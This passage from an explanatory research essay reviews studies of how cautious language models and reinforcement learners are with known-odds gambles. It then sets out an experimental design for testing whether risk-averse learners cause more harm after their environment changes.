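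One failure occurred when Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and asked how to divide a budget. Models that had been trained for caution directly on the gambles often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget on the risky bet, which was the most reckless choice.

Language models without this training have become less cautious over successive generations. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and measured the sure amount that each treated as equivalent. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, which is clearly risk-averse, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They also found that newer models answer more consistently, which they attribute to the models calculating expected values whatever the question is about.

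Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its sure amount shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on how Mikaelson and colleagues presented the choices. The largest shift among the other three models in that comparison was 0.19. A model that multiplies each payoff by its probability will give the same answer in any setting, but a cautious model also has to decide how much caution the setting calls for. One model is too little evidence for a general rule, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about gambles may not predict what a model does when it acts for itself.

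All of this concerns how a model treats gambles whose odds it already knows. It doesn't show whether a model trained to be cautious would also be careful in an environment it knows nothing about, where the difficulty is noticing that there is a gamble.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests the whole question. Queeney and Benosman vary attitude to risk and change the environment, but their learners' uncertainty does not depend on missing data. Jiang and colleagues' learners are missing data, but all of them are risk-neutral. Leike and colleagues measure failure after a change in the lava world and harm during training in a separate island environment, so no learner faces both. On the island, both learners stepped into the water more than 100 times before they had mastered the route.

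A direct test would train learners that share an algorithm, starting beliefs and number of training steps, and differ only in their attitude to risk. One would be risk-neutral, one averse to bad outcomes and one averse to ignorance. A fourth, with a bonus for exploring, would show how much of any later failure comes from caution and how much from an ordinary lack of exploration. All four would collect their own data.

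The test environment needs a safe route that can close and an alternative with a danger that a newcomer cannot recognise. GuardedMaze could work with small changes. The experimenters would train the learners with both routes open, then block the long path and add a way past the guard that an agent can learn only by meeting him. They should also run a second test that changes something harmless, such as the starting point, to check whether the cautious learners do worse after any change or only after one that forces them into places they avoided.

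The experimenters should count every harmful event in training, including those during exploration. Test runs of the current policy would miss much of this harm, as they did in the study of ORAC. They should then measure harm over a fixed number of steps after the change, once with the policies frozen and once with the learners still learning. They should report training harm and later harm separately, because readers will disagree about how likely the change is. Each reader could then divide the training harm that caution prevents by the later harm it adds to find the break-even probability of the change, as for the delivery robot.

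The experimenters should also swap the learners' records before the change, so that each learner faces it with the data the other collected. This would separate the effect of missing data from the effect of choosing cautiously after the change. In the original delivery example, the expected harm after the closure is about 7 with the neutral robot's records and 92 with the cautious robot's, whichever robot uses them, so the whole difference comes from the records. In the version with a small doubt about braking, a robot that plans for the worst does no harm with either set.

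Before the environment changes, the experimenters should compare each learner's predictions with the truth in the places it avoided, and note which dangers it overestimates or underestimates. This can help distinguish a cautious learner that does badly because it wrongly expects braking on ice to be safe from one that does badly despite accurate predictions. After the change, the experimenters should offer the cautious learners gambles with known odds to check that they are still cautious.

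The test would need far more runs than is usual in this field. If 92% of cautious learners and 7% of neutral ones crashed after the change, as in the delivery example, 20 runs of each would be enough to show the difference. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, the experimenters would need about 290 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to fix every learner's settings before seeing any results from the changed environment, because settings chosen to suit the change would in effect give the learner advance information about it.
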